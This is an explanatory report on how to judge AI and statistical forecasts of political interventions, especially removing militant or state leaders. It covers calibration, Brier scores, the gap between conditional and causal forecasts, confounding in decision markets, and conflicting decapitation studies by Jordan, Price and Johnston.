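# How Reliable AI Forecasts of Political Interventions Are

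## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Leader removal, which researchers call leadership decapitation, is the killing or capture of the head of a militant group or a state. Governments that attempt it usually want to make an insurgency fall apart, end a war or force a regime to give way. Officials can now ask AI systems whether removing a leader will have the effect they want. For example, an official responsible for a war against an insurgent group might ask whether removing the group's leader would end the fighting within a year.

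Suppose the reply contains an estimated 40% chance that the fighting stops within a year of the removal, a claim that the removal would shorten the war, and advice to go ahead. A system could get any one of these three parts right and the others wrong, even though they read as one answer.

The 40% is a conditional forecast because it gives the probability of an event given that someone removes the leader. A plain event forecast, such as the chance that the war ends this year, doesn't assume any particular action.

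The statement that the removal would shorten the war is an effect forecast, a prediction of the difference the action would make if someone imposed it on the current situation. The 40% probability the official sees cannot support that statement by itself, because the official also needs to know the chance that the war would end without the removal. If that chance were 35%, the removal might add five percentage points, but if it were 55%, the removal might make peace less likely.

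Advice to go ahead with an intervention is a consequentialist recommendation, meaning it rests on the belief that acting has better expected results than the alternatives. It requires judgments that conflict data do not contain, about how much a few percentage points of probability are worth in lives and money, and how heavily to weigh a tail outcome, which is an unlikely result with a very large harm or benefit, such as a wider war. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported that Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a June 2026 panel on forecasting that she wants predictive tools to inform her up to the point of decision, and a human to be accountable for what happens afterward.

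A probability is worth little unless the question is precise. In *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on prediction, Thomas Scherer of the foreign-policy think tank fp21 calls a question resolvable when it has observable criteria and a deadline. "Would the fighting end within a year?" has a deadline but no criteria, so it is unclear whether a truce that both sides break every week would count. ConflictForecast, a forecasting project described by the University of Cambridge, counts more than 50 deaths in a month as armed conflict. The official could use that threshold and ask whether deaths will stay below 50 a month for six consecutive months, starting before a given date. That question is narrower than the one the official had in mind, but someone can later check the answer.

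### Two kinds of AI forecaster

Statistical models learn from data on past conflict. Their builders pick an outcome, for example the number of people killed in a country in a month, and collect measurements that might foreshadow it, such as earlier violence, income, climate and political institutions. An algorithm finds the combination of measurements that best fits the historical outcomes, and the builders then enter current values to get a forecast. The best-known public example is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting contest in which the VIEWS team gave entrants data for 1990 to 2017, with about 100 measurements for every country and month.

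In a forecast that PRIO (2025) published for the following year, VIEWS predicted 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. The figure for Sudan had more than doubled in a month. CAST, a model from the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, predicts the number of violent events over a shorter period, up to six months ahead. According to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, while the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS.

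Single numbers like these don't show how likely different death tolls are. In the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months have no deaths, and the rest include a few catastrophes. An average of 1.2 expected deaths could describe a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and a government would want to know which. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked contestants for a full distribution of possible death tolls, including unlikely extremes.

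A model of this kind can also become less accurate when conditions change after the period it was fitted to. Scherer describes the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA set up in 1994 to predict state failure. Its model, fitted to data from 1955 to 1994, flagged 86% of the cases of instability in the following decade. When researchers applied it to 2005–2014, it flagged only 35%, because the causes of instability had changed and the equation had not been updated.

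Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions in words, can make forecasts without a table of data. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using them, with models now long superseded. In one, the model forecast next month's violence in a country using only what it had learned in training. In the other, it also received a summary of three months of news, scores for the tone of the coverage and for how hostile the reported events were, and weekly death counts for the past 12 weeks. In both, it had to choose a label (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimate the number of deaths.

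Researchers now more often ask for a probability. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four language models on 4,974 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each time, they gave a model the question, a date and the criteria for settling it, and the model returned one probability. To reduce the risk that a model remembered the outcome, they required its training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date.

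The line between the two kinds is blurring. ConflictForecast is a statistical model that uses newspaper text as its input, and Tiwari and colleagues were mainly interested in combining language models' probabilities with those of betting markets, crowds and statistical models. One difference still matters for the official's request. A statistical model can address the question only if somebody has coded past leader removals among its inputs, whereas a language model will return a number for any question that can be put into words, even if there is no sound basis for it. The only way to judge the number's quality is to check how accurate earlier forecasts from the same source were.

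### Calibration and the Brier score

One measure of a forecaster's record is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. A forecaster is calibrated at 20% if about one in five of the events they gave a 20% chance happened. The same check applies to other probabilities.

In an early example, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 forecasts of rain by their stated probability. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is within the stated range. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts carried information, since rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but the highest probabilities were much too high.

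Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the unusually accurate amateurs known as superforecasters, told the Harvard panel that good forecasting needs resolution as well as calibration. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that go on to happen than to those that do not. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster is only repeating the base rate, which is the frequency of the outcome in the set of past cases used for comparison.

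The Brier score rewards both. In its modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

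The squaring has a purpose. Suppose an event really has a 20% chance. The table gives the score for several possible forecasts of it.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

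The honest forecast of 20% has the lowest average score. The same is true for any event, because a forecaster who states probability *q* when the true chance is *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)² on average. The second term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Brier wrote that a man who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself", and he wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believed.

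The first term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the part of the score due to luck. No forecaster who knows only that the chance is 20% can get below 0.16 on average. Because this term varies with *p*, a Brier score needs to be compared with the score of a simple rival on the same questions. In the VIEWS data, for example, 13% of country-months have at least one death. Someone who states 13% for every country in every month, knowing nothing else about them, scores about 0.11. That looks far better than 0.25, but only because deaths in conflict are rare. In Brier's own worked example of ten forecasts, where it rained three times, the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale (his original runs to 2, twice today's maximum). Someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the gap between the two scores is evidence of the forecaster's skill.

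### What a single outcome can show

In spring 2026 The Economist asked RAND, an American research institute, to try its new AI forecasting system on Iran. The system put the chance of regime collapse or replacement by the end of the year at 20%, which was higher than many experts would have estimated. The run used no classified intelligence, and no human vetted the inputs or the result, although such vetting is customary for government commissions.

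Suppose an expert had said 5% when RAND's system said 20%. If the regime is still there on 31 December, the expert scores better, with 0.0025 against the system's 0.04. If the regime falls, the system scores better, with 0.64 against 0.9025. Even if the true chance was 20%, the expert would score better four times out of five. People judging by that one year would therefore usually conclude that the system had been alarmist, even though its forecast was exactly right.

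A single outcome gives a little evidence about which forecast was right. A collapse would be four times as likely if the 20% forecast was right as if the 5% forecast was, so it should move opinion somewhat toward 20%. Survival should hardly move opinion, since the two forecasts gave it probabilities of 80% and 95%. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

Even ten cases are weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who states 20% for ten unrelated events has roughly an 11% chance of seeing none of them happen. With a hundred such forecasts, 20 of the events would happen on average, but anything from 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. It takes a couple of hundred questions to tell whether a forecaster who says 20% is right or should have said 10%.

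The official is deciding about one leader in one insurgency, and a single outcome cannot show whether the 40% was sound. Trust in the forecast therefore has to rest on the system's record on other questions and on an argument that those questions resemble this one. The resemblance is harder to establish, because a record on elections, interest rates and monthly death counts may be weak evidence of how well the system can forecast what follows when a state kills an insurgent commander.

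### Why leader removal is a good test

Leader removal is a useful case for examining AI advice, partly because the question keeps coming up. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Killing Leaders Doesn’t Kill the System* (2026), in the first two months of 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Mexican forces killed the head of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, and American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By late November, American officials were debating whether to target senior Iranian leaders again, and they forecast opposite effects. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration debates strikes on senior Iranian leaders*, citing NBC News, reports that supporters argued strikes would help end the war, while opponents argued they would harden Tehran's position.

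AI forecasts can also be checked against the large sets of past cases that scholars have assembled, though scholars still disagree about what these cases show. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) found that campaigns against insurgents are more likely to end quickly after a leader is successfully removed. A 2026 commentary in the Miami Herald contrasts Johnston's work with that of Jenna Jordan of Georgia Tech, who stresses how well older and larger groups survive such removals. A confident answer from an AI system on this question therefore goes beyond what specialists who have the data agree on.

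Like political interventions generally, this case is hard to forecast because a political system is complex, with many actors who respond to one another and to the intervention. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?*, faults the Trump administration for never asking how Iran could try to blunt the American military advantage. Removing a leader makes forecasting harder still. Pascal (2026), in *Decapitation Strikes and the Problem of Strategic Prediction*, explains that intelligence analysts spend years learning how a particular leader reacts. Once that leader is dead, successors with no record in the job make the decisions, and much of what the analysts knew no longer applies.

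## Predicting an event and predicting the effect of an action

The official with the 40% forecast might also ask the AI system how likely the fighting is to stop within a year if nobody removes the leader. Suppose the answer is 25%. The 15-percentage-point difference may not be the effect of removal on the chance of peace, even if both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the futures in which somebody removes the leader may differ from the rest in other ways too.

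### Three probabilities

Let Y stand for an outcome, such as the collapse of a militant group within a year, and X for the removal of the group's leader. Three probabilities are easy to confuse:

- P(Y), the event forecast, is the chance that the group collapses.
- P(Y | X), the conditional forecast, is read as "the probability of Y given X". It covers all the futures where someone removes the leader, whatever led to the removal.
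- P(Y | do(X)) is the chance that the group would collapse if someone stepped in and removed the leader, in the situation as it stands. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives an everyday example of the third kind, which is whether my exam scores will improve if I review every day. Students who review daily probably get better marks, but many are also diligent in other ways, so P(good marks | daily review) includes the benefit of all that diligence. Intervening breaks the link between an action and the factors that usually lead to it, so a student who starts reviewing only because a researcher picked them at random gets the benefit of the reviewing alone.

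A decision needs two values of the third probability, one for acting and one for holding back. An effect forecast is the difference between them, P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X)). A conditional forecast suits someone who will only observe the removal, such as a neighbouring government planning for refugees. That government needs to know what usually accompanies a removal, whether or not the removal caused it.

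### An effect from nothing

An invented example shows how much predicting an event can differ from predicting the effect of an action. Of 1,000 militant groups, half are weak and half are strong. Within a year, 40% of the weak groups and 10% of the strong ones collapse. Removing a leader has no effect on whether a group collapses. But weak groups are worse at protecting their leaders, so 80% of them lose their leader, compared with 20% of the strong groups.

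| | Weak groups | Strong groups | Total collapses | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader removed | 400, of which 160 collapse | 100, of which 10 collapse | 170 of 500 | 34% |
| Leader not removed | 100, of which 40 collapse | 400, of which 40 collapse | 80 of 500 | 16% |

Collapse follows 34% of removals and 16% of non-removals. The true effect of removal is zero, but someone who looked only at the last column would think that it more than doubles the chance of collapse. This is selection bias, because the groups that lost their leaders already differed from those that kept them.

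The arithmetic shows where the error comes in:

P(Y | X) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34

P(Y | do(X)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

Both lines use the same collapse rates but different weights. The conditional probability uses the share of weak groups among those that lost a leader (80%), while the causal one uses their share among all groups (50%). *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the general formula, P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), where Z stands for the background factors and the sum runs over their possible values. The formula gives the right answer only if Z captures the factors that influence both the removal and the outcome. An analyst cannot use it without a record of which groups were weak, and a group's morale, money and internal trust are hard to observe from outside.

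Selection can also make removing leaders appear to help militant groups survive. Johnston warns that leaders tend to be removed at key moments, when a government may already be more likely to win or to lose. If governments mostly targeted strong groups, so that the 80% and the 20% were swapped, collapse would follow 16% of removals and 34% of non-removals.

A good track record won't reveal the mistake. A system that forecasts 34% for every removal and 16% for every non-removal is perfectly calibrated in the invented world, and its Brier score would beat that of a system that forecast 25% every time. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for observable actions from those for unobservable, "counterfactual" ones. Once the official has removed the leader, only the forecast for removal can ever be tested.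 Forecasts can also influence which action is taken, and so which forecast gets tested. If the official holds back because of a system's warning, nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

### Comparing successful attempts with failed ones

A randomised experiment would solve the problem, since leaders would be removed at random from weak and strong groups alike. Johnston calls an experiment on this question neither desirable nor feasible. Instead, researchers mainly look for past events that were close to random. Governments choose whom to target and when, so attempts are not random, but luck may largely decide whether an attempt succeeds. The Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, for example, survived one plot because his itinerary changed shortly beforehand. If success is close to chance, the groups whose leaders survived an attempt show what would have happened to the other groups had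 their leaders survived too. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had earlier applied the same idea to assassination attempts on national leaders.

The method works in the invented example. Suppose governments make attempts against 400 weak groups and 100 strong ones, and a coin toss decides whether each attempt succeeds. The successes and the failures then each involve 200 weak groups and 50 strong ones. Collapse follows 34% of both, so the difference is zero, as it should be. The 34% is still far above the 25% for all groups, but this doesn't bias the comparison because weak groups make up the same share of the successes and the failures.

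Now suppose that attempts succeed 60% of the time against weak groups and 30% against strong ones. Collapse would then follow about 37% of successes and 31% of failures. This six-point gap is a much smaller error than the original 18 points, but the true effect is still zero.

Johnston examined whether success is close to chance by comparing conditions in the year before successful and failed attempts to remove a leader. He collected 118 attempts from 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. He left out rumoured plots that never materialised and cases where the leader had escaped before the attempt began, because luck is a less convincing explanation for those. Democracy, income, army size, terrain height and distance from the capital were all similar. The successes came in somewhat more populous countries, but a difference that large would arise by chance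 about 7% of the time.

That is reassuring but far from proof. With about a hundred attempts, a test like this can easily miss a moderate difference. More importantly, the list covers characteristics of the state and the terrain but not how close the group was to collapse, the factor that misleads in the invented example.

Studies using this method have also found opposite effects. Rigterink (2021), in *The Wane of Command*, compared drone strikes in Pakistan that hit terrorist leaders with strikes that missed, and found that groups committed more attacks after a hit. Johnston found fewer insurgent attacks after a leader's removal. Both could be right, since they studied different groups in different places.

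Even if luck alone decides which attempts succeed, comparing successes with failures doesn't measure the effect of making an attempt. An official can order an attempt but can't guarantee that it succeeds. Suppose that 40% of groups collapse after a successful attempt, 30% if the government makes no attempt, and 20% after a failed one, because a narrow escape rallies the leader's followers. Comparing successes with failures gives a 20-point advantage. But about 40% of the attempts in Johnston's data succeeded, and at that rate ordering an attempt gives a 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28% chance of collapse, lower than the 30% chance with no attempt.

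Johnston acknowledges that his main comparison cannot show whether a difference comes from the successes, the failures or both. To separate them, he also matched attempts with otherwise similar cases, but matching can balance only measured factors, and he calls those results more speculative. The main comparison is the estimate in this literature best protected against selection bias, but it addresses a slightly different question from the official's. The matched results address the official's question but are more exposed to that bias.

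### The dispute over decision markets

People who design prediction markets have argued about the same problem for more than twenty years. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests they think the chance is about 30%. A decision market prices an outcome conditional on a choice, usually by refunding all bets about any option that isn't chosen. The economist Robin Hanson wants governments to choose policies this way, an idea he calls futarchy.

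*Conditional Markets*, Hanson's slides for a talk in June 2002, uses the example of moving troops. One contract pays $1 if the troops move, and another pays $1 if the troops move and war follows. If the first costs 50 cents and the second 10 cents, the implied chance of war if the troops move is 10/50 = 20%. A similar pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and decision makers can compare the two.

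Suppose the second figure is 5%. Moving the troops might provoke a war, but the prices could look the same even if moving them would deter one, because governments tend to move troops when their intelligence services expect an attack. Hanson named this problem decision selection bias. He warned that if traders think the deciders will use information the traders lack, prices may contradict the traders' own information about which choice is better.

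The deciders don't need to have secrets for this to happen. In 2015 a blogger writing as Anders_H, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagined American voters using a market to learn whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would affect the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. Meanwhile, a rebellion might overthrow the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and everyone knows what they are:

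| Kim's fate | Election winner | Number of states | States with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Survives | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Overthrown | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Overthrown | Bush | 2 | 0 |

The example assumes that the winner doesn't affect the risk of an attack in any of the seven states. If someone imposed either candidate on all seven, an attack would occur in two. But an attack occurs in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so market prices would imply a risk of 33% with Clinton and 25% with Bush. Voters who trusted the prices would elect Bush even though this wouldn't reduce the risk. The prices differ because Kim's survival is a hidden common cause. Clinton's victory is a sign that Kim is still in power, and only Kim would attack.

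A reader objected that if voters know Kim's fate by election day, traders can take it into account. Anders_H answered that the problem arises when people trade before Kim's fate becomes clear, and it becomes clear before the election.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that careless conditional markets have all the problems of observational studies. In 2025 Dynomight argued that letting the market make the decision doesn't help. In one example, a market chooses which of two coins to flip, and heads is the good outcome. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. The organisers then flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

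Coin A is the better choice given what people know at the start. But traders who buy contracts on coin B early have almost no risk of losing money, because if it is the tails coin, its price collapses, nobody flips it and the traders get their money back. A contract on coin B is therefore worth almost $1. A user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this market, and traders soon pushed coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* in the site's newsletter.

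In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson replies that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information the prices don't reflect. In one of his examples, a well-informed board leads a market to favour keeping a chief executive who should be dismissed, but he designed that example as a worst case and concludes from the others that the problem is rare. To avoid it, he proposes letting the market decide or letting the decision makers trade on what they know, and reading the prices just before a clearly announced moment of decision. If the generals had already traded on their intelligence, traders would learn nothing new from an order to move the troops.

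The first coin market ended well by this standard, since the prices were right once everyone knew what coin B was. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes a rejoinder from Dynomight that changes the timing. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Let *u* be the fair price of coin B before either happens. If the market closes first, the contract is worth 59 cents. If the truth comes out first, the contract is worth $1 with 59% probability, and otherwise the trader gets *u* back. So *u* = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41*u*), or about 74 cents. The market can now close while coin B is still overpriced, in which case the organisers would flip the worse coin.

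Hanson accepts this result. He says both coin markets go wrong because information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. To avoid this, he advises holding a new market just before each possible moment of decision, with waiting as a third option.

Critics have another objection, which applies even when the market has full control. The market's decision combines what many traders know, so each trader can learn something from it. Suppose a market decides whether to send army reservists home, and everyone expects it to do so only if traders in general think war is unlikely. The price of a bet on war if the reservists are sent home will then be low, even if sending them home makes war slightly more likely. Defenders answer that the trader whose bid tips the decision cannot treat that decision as new information. It is unclear how well this answers the objection when many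 traders each hold a different piece of the information.

Making the decision partly random would help. *Decision Selection Bias* proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise adopt. Hanson acknowledges that although this gives a good estimate of what happens without the change, the estimate of what happens with it could still be biased.

Hanson's conditions fit leader removal badly, though they may be practical for a company choosing a chief executive. A government cannot announce the moment of decision in advance, and its officials cannot trade on secret intelligence without revealing it. The decision also often waits for new intelligence, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. The Manifold newsletter calls the coin market a special case, partly because it depends on a revelation arriving before the decision, but that is normal for leader removal.

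### What carries over to language models

A language model that answers "if X happens, how likely is Y?" has no bets to refund, so it has no incentive to overprice the trick coin. But its answer can still differ from the effect of making X happen. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a good predictive model as one that infers which states of the world would most likely have produced what it observes, and predicts from there. If a prompt states that an army has killed an insurgent commander, the model should infer that the group was probably already in some trouble. That weakness then raises the forecast probability that the group will decline, even though the prompt didn't mention it.

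FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example. Its author asked Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, about a US law to pause the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and 8% if it did not. In its written reasoning, the model put the law's chance of passing at only 1.5% and described a world with the law as "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". The same shock would account for the damage. The forecast was a reasonable answer to the question, but it would have misled a policymaker who wanted to know the law's effect, because it would suggest that a pause makes disaster almost eight times as likely.

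The gap was larger because the law was unlikely to pass. When an action is expected, learning that someone took it provides little information about the world, but a surprising action needs an explanation, and the model builds that explanation into its forecast. The killing of a particular leader in a particular year will often be surprising.

FutureSearch changes the question by telling its forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision maker who will act soon. The forecaster then predicts the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, with other people free to react. The company says this gives causal answers if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is close, and it is hard to undo. A killing meets the last condition, but supplying the context is more difficult because the official may be unable to share the intelligence that prompted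 the question. The model may then treat the question as a hint about what the intelligence contains. The company bases its confidence in the method on reading the forecaster's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than comparing forecasts with outcomes.

Rewording the question also does not correct selection bias in the evidence. In the histories of the 1,000 invented groups, collapse followed 34% of removals and 16% of non-removals. A model that had learned from those histories could easily answer that removal works, even if the official asked in the most careful causal terms, unless it also had data on which groups were weak beforehand or could compare the successful attempts with the failed ones.

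## Whether removing leaders ends militant groups and insurgencies

Three political scientists have gathered much of the evidence on what happens after a group's leader is removed, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Jenna Jordan finds that removals rarely end militant groups and may help some survive. Bryan Price finds that removals shorten the lives of terrorist groups, and Patrick Johnston finds that they help governments end insurgencies.

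These conclusions differ more than the figures behind them. Jordan counted 17% of removals as successful. In Price's data, 30% of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Johnston estimates that removing a leader raises the chance that a campaign ends that year by 27 percentage points. All three agree that most groups survive the loss, at least at first. They disagree mainly about how many of the groups that ended would have ended anyway, a number that any forecast of a removal's effect has to estimate correctly.

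### What each study counted

Jordan's first study, published in 2009, covered 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a state targeted a group's leaders. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted a case as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years.

She also compared groups that had lost leaders with groups that had not, and summarised the results in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* after US forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Of the groups that lost leaders, 53% had fallen apart, compared with 70% of the groups that never lost one. The 53% is much higher than the 17% partly because it counts groups, and a group can lose several leaders before it collapses. The gap was widest for large groups. Among those with 500 to 1,000 members, she put the rate of collapse 46% lower after a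 removal than without one. It was 15% lower for religious groups and 7% lower for ideological groups, which include Marxists and white supremacists.

Ten years later, in *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan expanded the data to 1,276 removals between 1970 and 2016. She found that groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to end than other groups, but she no longer reported that they were less likely to. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were still the most likely to survive, and the most active groups became more active after a removal.

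In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and recorded 204 killings or captures of their top leaders. With a few exceptions, he included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them deadly. If a group went two years without an attack, he dated its end to the year of its last one.

He used a survival model, a statistical method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live with and without a treatment. It estimates the hazard rate, which is the rate at which groups of a given age end, among those that have lasted that long. In simplified form:

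h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the rate at age *t* for a group that has not lost a leader, and *x* is 1 if the group has lost one and 0 otherwise. Losing a leader multiplies the rate by exp(β), the hazard ratio. Price's full model also has terms for the group's allies, rivals, size and ideology, and for the wealth of the state it was fighting.

His hazard ratio for a group ending after it lost a leader was between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or the rest of the group's life. How much this changes a group's chance of ending depends on the baseline rate. If 3% of comparable groups would end in a given year without losing a leader, a ratio of 3.6 raises that to about 11%, and 6.7 raises it to about 20%.

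Price then let the effect vary with the group's age and got a ratio of exp(2.17 − 0.073*t*), where *t* is age in years. The ratio is 8.8 for a new group and 4.2 for a ten-year-old one. He concludes that removing leaders may have no effect on groups older than about twenty, although the formula still gives a ratio of 2 at that age and reaches 1, meaning no effect, only at about thirty. Few groups in his data lived that long, so the estimates for old groups are very uncertain.

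Johnston compared 46 successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with 72 failed ones. In a typical year, about 9% of the insurgencies in his data ended. An insurgency was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year with a successful attempt than in a year with a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. The 95% confidence interval for the 27-point difference is wide, from about 12 to 43 points, because there were so few attempts.

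In his matched comparison with years in which the government made no attempt, successful attempts raised the chance that the campaign ended by 28 percentage points, and failed attempts lowered it by 3, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Since 39% of attempts succeeded, these figures imply that ordering an attempt adds about 0.39 × 28 − 0.61 × 3 = 9 points, which would roughly double the usual chance that a campaign ends in a given year. However, the matched results are more exposed to selection bias than the 27-point estimate.

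### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement between Jordan and Price probably comes from groups that collapse soon after they form. A state needs time to find a group's leader, so the groups that never lose a leader include many of these short-lived ones.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose 100 groups fall apart within a year of their first attack, before anyone finds their leaders. Another 100 groups last longer, and states remove the leaders of 50 of them. Removal has no effect, and 25 groups later collapse in each set of 50. The collapse rate is then 50% for groups whose leaders were removed and 83% (125 of 150) for all the others, so removal wrongly appears to protect groups.

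Jordan's 53% and 70% could have arisen in this way. Price's data give some support to that explanation. His four-attack rule left out many short-lived groups, and a simple comparison of the remaining groups gives the opposite result to Jordan's. By 2008, 71% of those that had lost a leader had ended, compared with 58% of the others. His survival model also addresses the problem directly by comparing each group with others that had reached the same age.

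Weak groups are worse at protecting their leaders, and the model does not remove the selection bias this creates. Price controlled for several features of the groups and states, but none of them measures whether a group was already losing. To check for this bias, he looked at groups whose leaders died in accidents or from illness, because weak groups are no more likely to lose a leader in a car crash. These groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as others, which suggests that losing a leader in itself harms a group somewhat.

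The check is weak, though. The result could easily be due to chance, because Price had at most 16 such cases and none of those groups ended in the year its leader died. For removals by a state, the hazard ratio in the same year was 7.2. Price suggests that some groups had time to prepare for the death of a leader with a long illness. The difference would also appear if states tend to catch the leaders of groups that are already collapsing.

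Johnston's comparison guards against that better, but it could still fail, as some of his cases show. His list of successes includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lankan soldiers killed in 2009 as they overran the group's last territory. The army was about to win whether or not he survived, and its advance also made his death likely. A few such cases among 46 could account for a noticeable share of the 27 points.

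Price and Johnston counted only top leaders, while Jordan also counted the level below them, which probably lowered her estimates. Miller (2023), in a review also titled *Leadership Decapitation*, reports that Jordan's own data show a larger fall in activity after the loss of a top leader than after the loss of senior deputies. Jordan defends her approach by arguing that governments target deputies too, so studying only top leaders makes the policy look better than it is. Her argument matters for judging a whole campaign of killings, but an official asking about the head of a group needs the figures for top leaders alone.

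Johnston and Price also define an ending differently. Johnston counted a campaign as over if violence fell below a minimum level in the year of the attempt. Price counted El Salvador's FMLN, an alliance of guerrilla groups, as having ended in 1991, when it signed a peace agreement with the government. A higher chance of "ending" in his data therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of defeat.

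Price and Jordan disagreed publicly about how long to wait for an effect. Price thought Jordan's two-year test was too strict, and compared it to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. In *Article Review 15*, a joint review of Price's and Johnston's articles, Jordan (2012) replied that 70% of the groups in Price's study were still active after two years. She wrote that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have been responsible. Both objections are reasonable, because a longer wait captures slow effects but also makes it more likely that something else ended the group. A government that wants a war to end soon should give more weight to the two-year figure.

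In the same review, Jordan called Johnston's study "incredibly rigorous" but questioned his comparison group. Groups whose leaders survived an attempt may have lost other leaders earlier, so they do not show what happens to groups that have never lost a leader. This could bias his result in either direction, because earlier losses might have left those groups weaker than average or might be a sign that they are unusually hard to defeat. She also noted that the campaigns he studied stop in 2003, so they miss many later removals that did not end the group. Johnston similarly warned that his study includes only ten removals of Islamist leaders and no Islamist insurgencies from after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

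The researchers disagree even more about which groups are vulnerable. Jordan finds religious groups especially resilient, but Price finds them almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. Johnston finds no clear difference for Islamist insurgencies. Jordan also reports that removing leaders rarely works against groups with more than 500 members, whereas size made no difference in Price's data.

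The studies come closest to agreeing on the effect of a group's age. Jordan and Price both found that removing leaders has much less effect once a group is about twenty years old. Johnston found the opposite. In his data, removal increased the chance of victory by 46 points in campaigns older than ten years and by 28 points in younger ones. But he had only 27 observations from long campaigns, and Jordan suspects that using more age bands would have changed the result. A forecast for a young group can therefore draw on more consistent evidence than one for a large or religious group.

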